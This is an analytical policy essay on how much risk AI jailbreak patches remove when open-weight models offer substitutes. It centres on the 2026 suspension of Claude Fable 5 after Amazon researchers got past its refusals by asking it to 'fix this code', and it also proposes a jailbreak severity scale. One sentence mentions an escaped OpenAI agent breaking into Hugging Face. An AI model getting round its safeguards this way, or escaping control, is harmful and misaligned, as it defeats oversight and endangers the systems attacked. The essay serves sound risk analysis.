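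The analogy probably makes displacement look harder than it is. A burglar who moves to a new area has to travel, learn the streets and risk being seen, while someone who uses AI through a hosting company may only have to change a setting. But running a very large model privately takes more money and skill than stealing an older car.

Researchers could get a better estimate from an experiment. They could pay people to finish a harmless task that a hosted model has been set up to refuse, then record how many find another model, how long they take and how well they do the task. This would measure how hard it is to switch models in practice, though participants might give up sooner than a committed criminal.

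### Different attackers, different results

A single value for each input hides large differences between attackers. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they will spend. All six could affect these inputs. For example, an attacker with money and infrastructure can run a large open-weight model, and one with subject knowledge can get more out of a weak model.

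Amateurs depend on jailbreaks they find online, while professionals can develop new ones. For both groups, the substitute produces 40% as much harm as the hosted model.

| Group | $p$ | $q$ | $s$ | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Professionals | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 21% |

If there are ten amateurs for every professional, but each professional can do ten times as much harm, the patch removes about 36% of the total risk. A company that counted blocked users instead would get a much higher figure, because most of them would be amateurs.

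Protection against amateurs still matters. In biology, the main concern is often that AI could let many more people attempt something that previously required an expert. But a patch that works well against the most common attackers may do little to stop the most dangerous ones.

#### Losing sight of an attacker

A patch can also move an attacker from a monitored service to an unmonitored one. Suppose the company would have caught half of the attackers who jailbroke its model in time to prevent harm. The effective value of $H$ is then 50 instead of 100, and the patch in the middle row removes 39% of the risk instead of 60%, because monitoring would already have prevented some of the harm.

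With very good monitoring, the patch could increase the total risk. If the company would have caught 70% of successful attackers, the effective $H$ is 30. If $s$ is 0.9 and $h$ is 40, each blocked attacker causes an average harm of 36, and the patch increases the total risk by about 8%.

A company would need strong evidence before leaving a jailbreak open for this reason. It would have to know that it catches most attackers in time, but companies seldom know how many they miss. A jailbreak that spreads online could also attract far more users than a monitoring team can handle. The calculation better supports investigating suspicious accounts, and perhaps alerting the authorities, before closing them.

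### What delay is worth

The formula treats $h$ as fixed, but open-weight models keep improving. If $h$ rises from 40 to 100 over six months as they catch up with today's hosted model, the share of the risk that the patch removes falls from 60% to 30% when $s$ is 0.5, and from 42% to 5% when $s$ is 0.9. The company will probably have released a more capable model by then, and patches to that model will protect its newer abilities from misuse. A patch is most valuable soon after a hosted model gains a dangerous ability, and loses much of its value as open-weight models gain the same ability.

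A temporary benefit can still prevent lasting harm if defenders use the time, though the formula does not count this. Suppose they fix 10% of the remaining flaws in important software each month. After six months they will have fixed 47%, and an attacker who had to wait that long for an open-weight model will have about half as many flaws to use.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues argue that this gave defenders a head start before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about four months later. Restricting access is a stronger measure than a patch, but patches serve the same purpose for a public hosted model, since an unpatched jailbreak would let attackers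 use the model for attacks during the months when defenders are supposed to be ahead.

The number of flaws found overstates how much safer people became, because software companies still have to fix each flaw and users have to install the fix. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help attackers, because an AI model can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Publishing thousands of fixes therefore creates thousands of short periods in which someone could exploit a flaw before users install the fix. Defenders' head start is more useful if companies also shorten those periods.

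Short delays probably achieve much less. Z.ai delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights by only two weeks, while selected security partners had access. The company's tests with outside researchers and security firms found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Two weeks may be enough to report flaws like these, but many users won't have installed the fixes by then.

#### Whether the head start was necessary

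Some people think warnings about open-weight hacking models exaggerate the value of delay. In autumn 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that this would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence of a major change.

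A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was less sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult period. Lambert also noted that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, an attacker would still need to get people to visit the malicious website.

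This is a reasonable argument that $H$ is lower than some warnings implied, at least for hacking. It is weaker evidence about what an earlier release would have done. Defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, so the delay whose value Lambert questions may partly explain why the first few weeks were calm. Criminals may also need more than a month to build a new model into their operations.

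Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware group can. A six-month delay helps a lot with a browser that updates itself, but may make no difference for hospital equipment that still runs the same software a year later.

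## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a jailbreak adds little risk, so patching it removes little. Anthropic made this argument to the US government in June 2026 but at first failed to persuade it. A government order over a jailbreak led the company to withdraw its two most capable models for 19 days, though Anthropic said an open-weight Chinese model could do everything the jailbreak had achieved.

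### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers meant to block the model's most dangerous hacking abilities.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who heard about it the same day.

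Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. In the early evening, the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

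The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer who received a copy from Anthropic with a request for an opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

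A script that tests a security fix can look a lot like an attack. Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a very long username. To test the fix, a programmer enters one and checks that the program keeps running. The same test will crash any unpatched copy. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went further and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

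Moussouris considers all of this routine defensive work and denies that it was a bypass. The Atlantic, which Willison quotes, reported that Anthropic was not paying Moussouris. But Anthropic chose Moussouris as the reviewer, and no other outside expert appeared to have read the report at the time.

### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. By 30 June, Anthropic had named those models.

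| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's report | Other models that could do it, in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|
| Identified the vulnerabilities | Many weaker models, such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Demonstrated how to exploit one of them | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

Kimi K2.7 matters most here because its weights are public. In the formula from the previous section, a patch reduces the expected harm per attacker by $(p-q)(H-sh)$. For these tasks the substitute is as good as the hosted model, so $h = H$. If it also complies without a jailbreak, $s$ is close to 1 for anyone willing to switch. The reduction is then close to zero however well the patch works.

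Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked no ability unique to Mythos. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, and had made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers had bypassed the classifiers for requests within this margin, but had not elicited the harmful behaviour it guards against.

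Dozens of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They wrote that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the results. But Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is weak evidence about what the technique did. It is better evidence that people who use these models for security work did not consider Fable 5 unique.

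### The government's account, and Amazon's

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks held Anthropic responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small" (quoted in mjtsai, 2026).

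A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said that the first call contained no technical details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

The same article reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which would be a much more serious jailbreak than the one Moussouris describes. If that is true, a comparison with Kimi K2.7 on a few easy flaws would be irrelevant. However, the article includes no example of a result that weaker models couldn't match. Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one potential jailbreak, and its tests covered only Amazon's report, so they can't rule out that another company had found something worse.

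Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Kessler named CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments, and confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order.

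Amazon has said little. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. People familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of other developers' models. That broader concern is hard to reconcile with an order aimed at only one developer.

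Officials may also have had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials were unhappy about which foreign organisations had access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House suspected that a group linked to China had obtained access, though Anthropic says nobody raised this during the talks about the jailbreak. The order is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was.

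### The patch and its costs

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest Fable 5 may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8.

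Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. So after the patch, someone who repeats Amazon's request will usually get an answer from Opus 4.8, which can do what the classifier stops Fable 5 from doing. For the reported tasks, the patch probably removed almost no risk, while making Fable 5 less useful to programmers. It reduces risk only if the technique would also have worked on harder tasks, where an attacker would get less help from Opus 4.8 than from Fable 5.

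Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against the first prediction, at least for the technique as Amazon described it. The extra false alarms support the second, but Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

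According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That would imply that Amazon's technique had not seriously weakened the original safeguards, a striking judgement from the department that had issued the order. But the public learned of it from the company under review, which does not say that CAISI checked the 99% figure.

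The government explained its reversal only in general terms. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, referred to an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". DW adds that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and address them proactively. It is unclear whether the new classifier, these promises or a fresh look at the original evidence persuaded officials.

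### Easy tasks and hard ones

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report could be obtained from other models, but much weaker evidence that the technique couldn't have unlocked anything more. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, reproduced the exploit demonstration, so that task can't show how much more the most capable model could have done.

Earlier comparisons of Mythos had the same problem. Epoch AI found that many early tests were too easy to show a real gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in developing exploits. Harder tests such as ExploitBench later revealed it.

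The jailbreak was narrow, as Anthropic said, because it worked for one kind of request, but a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous. If "fix this code" had worked on the hardest flaws that Mythos can find, an attacker could have pasted in widely used open-source software and found previously unknown vulnerabilities, without needing help with any other part of an attack.

A better experiment would start with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and widely available models miss. Testers would ask Fable 5 to fix the code and count how many of those flaws it revealed. They would need a fairly large set, because if Fable 5 revealed none of 20 flaws, the true rate at which it reveals such flaws could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the AI Security Leaderboard. If it revealed none of 100, the upper limit would fall to about 3%.

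There is reason to think the technique would not have given attackers the most valuable part of Mythos. mtslive argues in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that Mythos is furthest ahead of other models in long operations, such as taking over a network in 32 steps. Careful prompting might get one forbidden answer past a classifier, but avoiding detection throughout such an operation is much harder. This supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, but it also means Anthropic compared the models on short tasks, where they were likely to differ least.

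### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the argument in June was about how severe the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no common way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
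| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
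| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if a narrow technique has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

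If a jailbreak adds no capability, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples: a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

#### Log4Shell then and now

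Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In the hypothetical, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell that month, when no other tool can. The capability gain is large because an attacker learns of a way into a huge number of computers. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth, but assessors could raise the final level because the flaw is so serious.

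If someone used the same jailbreak today and the model gave the same answer, the jailbreak would be CJS-0. The baseline has moved because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the answer would provide no capability gain.

If Anthropic's comparison is correct and complete, the Amazon technique would also be CJS-0. That score would depend only on the first axis, so the choice of test tasks matters a great deal. An assessor who tries a powerful jailbreak only on easy flaws will find no capability gain and stop scoring. Before giving a zero, assessors should try the technique on tasks that widely available tools can't do.

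#### A baseline that keeps moving

A rating also needs a date, because the models available for comparison change. Kimi K2.7 was a reasonable open-weight comparison in June, but Kimi K3 came out in July and GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits on its own, came out in August. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that deserved a high score on 1 July might have deserved a lower one by September. A score can also rise when a developer releases a stronger model with the same weakness, since the technique may then unlock something that no other model offers. Anthropic would have to repeat its comparison after each such release.

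Baselines can change within weeks. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that no model had completed before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

GPT-5.5 has safeguards, so an attacker may need a jailbreak to use its hacking abilities. If assessors count those abilities as widely available, a jailbreak that works on both companies' models could get a low score at each, because the other model provides the same help. Each company would then have a reason to leave its model unpatched. To avoid this, assessors could count only what another model will do without a jailbreak, or what an attacker can get from open-weight models. This distinction did not matter in the Fable 5 case if the other models found the flaws without a jailbreak.

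0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework* takes the opposite approach, raising the score when a jailbreak works on more models. It adds up the shares of vendors ($BV$), models ($BM$) and subjects ($RT$) that the jailbreak affects, along with the quality of the output ($FD$), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD).$$

A jailbreak that works on every subject with an output quality of 0.8 scores 6.05 out of 10 if it affects one of five vendors and one of ten models, and 9.4 if it affects all five vendors and all ten models. This scoring is a sensible way to decide how many companies need a warning, but capability gain is a better guide to how much risk one company's patch would remove.

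#### Who does the scoring

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) welcomes the draft but doubts that AI companies should own a scale that grades their models. It would prefer an independent owner such as OWASP, a non-profit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic proposed the scale just after a dispute in which its first rule would have favoured Anthropic. Amazon's involvement and the ban on lowering a score provide some protection.

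The same article warns against relying on severity alone. Software companies have long used a similar score for ordinary flaws, but the score omits whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and what the affected system controls. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers, even if the same prompt jailbroke both.

CNAS proposed four different axes while Fable 5 was still offline. One of them, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for this, though one would be useful if Mythos' main advantage is in long operations.

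### Whether one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model

Anthropic's broader objection was that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. The company argued that treating one such jailbreak as sufficient grounds to withdraw a model would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none of them exceeded the standard Mythos had set. Anthropic had encouraged that way of thinking. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Some Democrats were also worried. Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal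 and financial systems "very concerning."

The official explained why a jailbreak of Fable 5 deserves more scrutiny than one of a weaker model. This jailbreak was a security problem, but the official's reply doesn't show that it gave access to what makes Mythos dangerous.

The government's demand also looks inconsistent with what was already public. CNAS notes that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 described a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute had developed within hours for single exchanges and extended within days to longer agentic tasks. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably considered this one narrower. The jailbreak was still arguably more worrying than "fix this code", since it worked on longer tasks. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government several times about the planned release, and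 officials had not objected.

Officials had a better case for a short pause than for the order they issued. On 12 June nobody had published the comparison tests, and a bypass found within two days of release might have been the first of many. A company can reverse a pause on a hosted model, but it can't undo a successful attack. But the order also took away Mythos 5, which nobody had needed a jailbreak to use, from Glasswing partners who were repairing important software with it. Sending all of Fable 5's security-related requests to Opus 4.8 while both sides investigated would have been less drastic, and Anthropic could have done this itself when Amazon first reported the problem.

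The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules cover the "release" of a technology to a foreign national, which normally means handing over something like source code. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the weights. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, but under the department's own rules, potential access alone is not a release.

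Kessler nevertheless told the House committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. In June those tools took a hosted model offline within about five hours, but they could not have recalled Kimi K2.7, which anyone could still download and use to find the same vulnerabilities.

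## Marginal-risk arguments in release policy

In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic defended a hosted model by pointing to an open-weight one that could do the same tasks. Developers of open-weight models, in turn, point to closed ones. Moonshot justified publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro partly on the grounds that more capable closed models had been public for at least three months. Either argument can be sound in a particular case. But if every developer relies on such arguments, total risk can keep rising while each truthfully reports that its own model adds very little.

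### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a six-step framework for these comparisons, adapted from computer security. Its 25 authors came from universities, non-profits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which have a commercial interest in open models. The table applies the six steps to Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

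| Step | Question | GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would do what, and with what resources? | A criminal group builds exploits for widely used software |
| Existing risk | What can they do without this release? | Use Kimi K3, or jailbreak a better hosted model |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Patches, filters and monitoring on hosted models, and software updates |
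| Evidence of marginal risk | What does the release add, given those risks and defences? | Better exploits than Kimi K3 offers, with no company watching |
| Ease of defending against new risks | How well can defenders adapt? | They can use GLM-5.3 to find flaws in their own code |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer? | How many blocked attackers switch models, and how quickly users install fixes |

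Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. For instance, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not check whether a web search does too. Such a study could be right about the danger, but it can't show that the model increased it.

They also applied the framework themselves. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, because modified open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce. In the software case, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption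 looks much weaker now that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on Firefox.

#### Where jailbreaks and patches come in

Evidence about jailbreaks affects the estimate of existing risk. If a public jailbreak transfers to the best hosted models, the criminal group already has access to those models' abilities. Evidence about patches and monitoring belongs under existing defences, because patches and monitoring determine how long that access lasts. Both kinds of evidence affect the estimate of how much risk GLM-5.3 adds.

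ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software, shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | What GLM-5.3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's previous model | Below 27.2% | More than 27 points |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 22 points |
| Leading American models in July, with filters off | 76.2% | Nothing |

The last row is the right baseline only for attackers who can get past the American models' safeguards. Let $q$ be the chance that an attacker can do so, and suppose that everyone else uses the best open-weight model. If the scores stand for harm, publishing GLM-5.3 raises the expected harm per attacker by

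$$(1-q)(54.4-32.2).$$

The increase is about 2 points when hosted models are badly defended ($q$ = 0.9) and about 21 points when they are well patched ($q$ = 0.05). Good patching therefore makes an open release more harmful at the margin, because more attackers depend on open-weight models. Patching still lowers total harm, whether or not Z.ai publishes.

### Four arguments about releases and patches

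People draw quite different conclusions from comparisons like these. Four arguments come up repeatedly.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Attackers can already jailbreak hosted models that are at least as capable. A release adds risk only if it gives them something new. | Publishing weights adds little risk |
| Substitutes | Open-weight models offer similar help. Nobody can patch the copies people have downloaded. | Patching hosted models removes little risk |
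| Head start | Hosted models gain dangerous abilities first. Their safeguards hold while defenders prepare. | Safeguards on hosted models prevent harm even if open-weight models catch up |
| Accumulation | Developers compare each release with the latest models. Small increases add up. | Total risk can become unacceptable although every release seemed acceptable |

#### Attackers can jailbreak hosted models anyway

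Kapoor and colleagues support part of the jailbreak argument. They warn researchers not to assume that hosted models are inherently safer, and say they should examine how well the safeguards work. Moonshot's defence of Kimi K3.1 Pro also depends on how well those safeguards work, since a better closed model is a useful baseline only if attackers can get its help.

Whether attackers can jailbreak a model depends on which company made it. In FAR.AI's tests, public techniques produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert might break all four, while someone copying prompts from a forum would probably break only Grok and Gemini.

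The argument also compares temporary access with permanent access. Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak for a hosted model every two months, and the company patches each one after two weeks. The attackers then have jailbroken access about a quarter of the time, and the company may notice them. They can use a downloaded model at any time, which matters most for long projects.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the contrast isn't always so sharp, because some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. A hosted model with an unrestricted fine-tuning service is a fair baseline for as long as the company leaves the service open.

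#### Open-weight models exist anyway

Companies that host their own models also use the substitutes argument. Anthropic made it about Fable 5, and OpenAI has written it into its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, a rival's release without comparable safeguards could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined when this is true. They work at GovAI, a British research organisation. For misuse to stay at the same level when a company weakens its safeguards to match a rival's, three conditions have to hold:

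- Attackers already know that the rival's model can help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely. For example, a criminal could ask a hosted model to debug some code, which looks harmless, and it could find a subtle flaw that the open-weight model would miss. The criminal could then ask the open-weight model to write the attack, which the hosted model would refuse to do. Patching the hosted model could stop this attack even though nobody can patch the open-weight model.

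A model's fame also matters, because someone who has heard of only one popular chatbot may give up if it refuses, not knowing that an open-weight model would have answered. The substitutes argument is therefore strongest for informed attackers doing tasks that many models can do, such as finding the simple flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5.

#### Safeguards buy time

OpenAI's treatment of Astra fits the head-start argument. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented preliminary evidence that the model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. By September, OpenAI had concluded that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra than for any earlier model.

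There is good evidence that hosted models gain such abilities first. Recent estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking. The evidence that safeguards hold in the meantime is weaker, because the UK AI Security Institute has broken them quickly with inside help. Even when safeguards hold, the delay helps only if defenders use it.

An attacker could also end the head start by stealing the weights, and could then run the most capable model without any filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that there were no confirmed public cases of this as of December 2025, but that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A company relying on a head start therefore needs to protect its weights as well as patch jailbreaks.

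The head-start and substitutes arguments can both be true of the same model, the first when it is released and the second once open-weight models have caught up.

#### Small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can substantially increase total risk even if the marginal risk of each appears acceptable. If each release raises the risk by 10%, and every developer considers that tolerable, the risk after eight releases is about 2.1 times its original level ($1.1^8$), and after 24 it is almost ten times as high.

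A recent baseline can hide how much capability has grown. On Moonshot's own hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which was already available, so by that comparison the release added nothing. But the share of tasks it solved was 48 percentage points higher than for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published about three months earlier.

Williams and colleagues call this kind of gradual growth a "boiling frog" dynamic. They contrast it with a "race to the bottom", in which one developer drops its safeguards and others quickly follow to avoid losing customers.

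Adding up the risk from each release can overstate the total. An attacker may need only one good model, in which case ten similar models are little more dangerous than one, and defences can improve between releases. The total risk then depends on the best model an attacker can get and how well prepared the targets are, rather than on the number of releases. This reasoning rebuts the simple 10% calculation, but it is less reassuring about the actual sequence of releases. In about three months, the best score among the open-weight models in Moonshot's comparison rose from 33.3% to 85.7%, and software defences are unlikely to have improved as quickly.

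### When each side uses the other as its baseline

The jailbreak and substitutes arguments support each other. An open-weight developer can argue that releasing its model adds little risk because hosted models are easy to jailbreak, while a hosted-model company can argue that patching prevents little harm because the open-weight model is available. Each argument holds only as long as the other developer does nothing to reduce the risk from its own model.

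Suppose a jailbroken hosted model leads to harm of 100, a new open-weight model to harm of 90, and the best older open-weight model to harm of 30. Attackers have a 90% chance of jailbreaking the hosted model, or 10% if the company patches it. Anyone who fails uses the best open-weight model available. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Hosted company | Open-weight developer | Expected harm | Reduction |
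|---|---|---|---|
| Does not patch | Publishes | 99 | 0% |
| Patches | Publishes | 91 | 8% |
| Does not patch | Withholds | 93 | 6% |
| Patches | Withholds | 37 | 63% |

If the hosted company alone patched its model, it would prevent only 8% of the harm, and if the open-weight developer alone withheld its model, it would prevent only 6%. Together they could prevent 63%. If both keep assuming that the other will not change what it is doing, neither will act or consider itself responsible.

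Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025, rated a model "critical" only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", as quoted by Williams and colleagues. If two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical, because the catastrophe could occur with only one of them. Meta replaced the framework in April 2026.

Courts have dealt with similar excuses. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some legal systems would hold every owner liable. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI company doesn't directly injure anyone when a criminal misuses its model, but it shows that a company can be held responsible for harm that would have happened without it.

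### What open weights are good for

Withholding a model also prevents beneficial uses. Hospitals and other organisations can run open-weight models on their own machines instead of sending confidential records to another company. Developers can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and poorer countries and universities can build on systems they could not afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing power alone to train Meta's now outdated Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million.

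Open weights also matter for safety research. The experiments on shared representations, refusal directions and internal attacks described earlier all depended on access to models' internals. Researchers can repeat such work on open models years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Defenders benefit too, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself from an escaped OpenAI agent.

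Kapoor and colleagues add that open models spread power. If a few companies host every model, they decide what everyone else may ask. Customised open models could also prevent a single flaw from affecting every product at once. This benefit is uncertain, since Tse and colleagues note that many products may be built on the same few open-weight models and share their weaknesses.

The six-step framework has no way to weigh these benefits against the risks, as its creators acknowledge, so it isn't enough to decide whether a developer should publish. Anyone who weighs the two should measure both against the same baseline. If GLM-5.3 adds little risk because a similar model is already free to download, it probably also adds little benefit for a hospital that could use the existing one. It may still lower prices or offer a better licence, but a developer can't fairly weigh all the benefits of open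 weights against the small added risk of one release.

### Choosing a better baseline

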